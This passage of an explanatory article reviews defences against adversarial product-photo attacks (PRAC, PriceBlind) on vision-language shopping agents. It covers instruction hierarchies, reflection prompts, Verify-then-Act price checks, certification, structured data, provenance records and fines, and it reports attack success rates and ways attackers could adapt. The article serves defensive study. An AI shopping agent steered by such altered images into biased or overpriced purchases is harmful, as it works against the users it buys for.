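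A developer could also certify the agent's choice directly. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends smoothing to models that write text by having a classifier sort the answers into categories. It also shows that 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies can suffice with little loss. In shopping, the categories could be the products on the page. The agent would still have to run many times on each page, and the same limit on size would apply. The certificate would also guarantee only that the choice is stable, not that it is good. When it acted without reasoning, Kimi-VL almost always picked the first product, so it would get a strong certificate. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that certifying a whole multimodal system from image to action remains difficult.

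### Warnings and second thoughts

Changing the agent's instructions takes almost no effort. Seip and Hein tried two such defences against PRAC. In the first, an instruction hierarchy, they told the model to obey its developer first, then the user, then any text in images, and last any text from web pages and other tools. In the second, a reflection prompt, they showed the model its own choice and asked whether it was truly the best product on the page.

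| Model | PRAC, no defence | Instruction hierarchy | Reflection prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 93.3% | 91.9% | 66.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.5% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Kimi-VL | 97.7% | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| EvoCUA | 75.4% | 67.9% | 62.3% |

The instruction hierarchy does little against PRAC, because PRAC's image contains no instruction for the model to ignore. It is better suited to attacks that use written instructions such as "Choose this product".

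Reflection fails for a different reason. The model reviews its choice using the same altered picture, so it usually rates the choice as highly as before. The largest drop, 26.7 points on Qwen3-VL, could partly come from the model changing its answer when questioned. Seip and Hein tried to avoid this when wording the prompt, since a question like "Are you sure?" suggests that the answer was wrong. Running the same prompt on unaltered pages would show how often Qwen3-VL changes its choice without any manipulation.

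Warning the model about altered images doesn't help much either. Malik and colleagues told LLaVA that an image might be, or certainly was, adversarial. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the warnings helped only marginally under strong attacks, though they helped somewhat when the encoder was already robust.

### Checking the choice before buying

An agent doesn't have to trust its vision model with a decision that a simple program can check. Qian and Kang propose a design called Verify-then-Act, in which a separate module that isn't a neural network checks critical conditions before the agent may click. They sketch the idea without listing its steps, but for a price limit it would work roughly as follows:

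1. The program extracts the limit from the user's request, such as "under $50".
2. The agent proposes a product.
3. A separate text reader, or the page's own code, supplies the price of that product.
4. The program compares the two numbers and allows the click only if the price is within the limit. Otherwise the agent has to choose again or ask the user.

On PriceBlind's two-item pages, this cut the attack's success from 82% to 12%, and adding FARE cut it to 9%. No other defence tested worked nearly as well. But accuracy on unaltered pages fell from 96% to 88%, and to 87% with FARE, so the agent failed about three times as often on those pages. Some of these failures are probably purchases that the program blocked by mistake. With both defences, the agent failed on 13% of unaltered pages but bought the expensive item on only 9% of attacked ones, so the failures can't all be expensive purchases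 unless the attack made the agent less likely to buy the expensive item.

A perfect check would have stopped every attack, since the two prices on each page were far apart. The attacks that still succeeded presumably did so because a price was misread or matched to the wrong item. Qian and Kang warn that attackers could target the text reader next. A seller who can change only a photo would find that attack hard if the shop prints the price outside the photo, and harder still if the program takes the price from the page's code.

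The check works against PriceBlind because that attack makes the agent break an explicit rule. It can't detect a biased choice among products that all meet the user's requirements. In the T-shirt example, the program would approve any of the five shirts, so PRAC's pictures would pass every time. If the user adds a limit that two of the shirts exceed, the agent chooses among the other three, and the seller only has to make sure that its shirt is one of them.

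To keep the photo from influencing the agent's choice, a rule has to settle the choice as well as limit it. With "the cheapest white T-shirt with at least four stars", the photo has no role once the program has found the shirts that qualify. A seller would have to manipulate the price or the reviews instead. The agent could also pick at random among suitable products, which would give each one an equal chance of being chosen. But people often buy clothes for how they look, and both rules ignore that information.

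A less drastic option is to have the agent rate each product on its own, without the others on screen, and let a program compare the ratings. PRAC raises a picture's share of attention at the expense of its rivals, which would be absent here. But an edit that makes the product itself look better to the model could still work. Seip and Hein didn't test this.

### What the marketplace can do

Marketplaces already re-encode the photos that sellers upload, and PRAC's results suggest that this alone defeats an attacker who doesn't plan for it. But an attacker can learn how a shop processes photos by uploading one and downloading the shop's copy. The shop can make this harder by varying the size, crop and compression each time an agent requests the page. The attacker would then need an edit that survives all the variations, as PriceBlind's partly does. This evidence comes from PRAC's and PriceBlind's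 simulated tests, which used fixed settings. The attack by Lin and colleagues, which allowed visible changes, mostly survived such processing.

Shops can also give agents structured data, such as price, material and size in separate fields. Qian and Kang ran a preliminary test of this with PriceBlind. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on an agent that saw only the screenshot, 52% on one that also received the page's code, and 13% on one that received only the code. Changed pixels shouldn't affect an agent that doesn't see them, so the 13% probably reflects ordinary mistakes or a flaw in the test. Qian and Kang warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

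Having agents rely on text instead of photos would protect them from altered pixels but expose them more to altered words. Jiang and colleagues got much larger gains from rewriting descriptions than from editing images. Structured fields help only if the shop limits what sellers can enter, for example to a number or a choice from a fixed list, and checks some entries against the product.

A provenance record is a signed history of a photo that lists the camera or program that made it and any later edits. C2PA, an industry standard, defines one format for these records. A shop could require them and scrutinize photos without them more closely. But a record can't show what an edit does to a model, and a seller can sign an altered photo as easily as an unaltered one. The record would be most useful in a dispute, because it ties the seller to a specific file. The attack papers don't test this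 defense.

Penalties are also only a proposal. They have to outweigh what the seller expects to gain. If an altered photo earns an extra $2,000 before the shop reviews it, and the review catches half of such photos, a fine has to exceed $4,000 to make the attempt unprofitable. A seller with a new account may abandon it rather than pay, so the shop would need to take a deposit or hold back some of the seller's earnings for a while. The shop should fine a seller only when it has evidence of the edit itself, such as a camera original that differs from the upload by a pattern with no photographic purpose.
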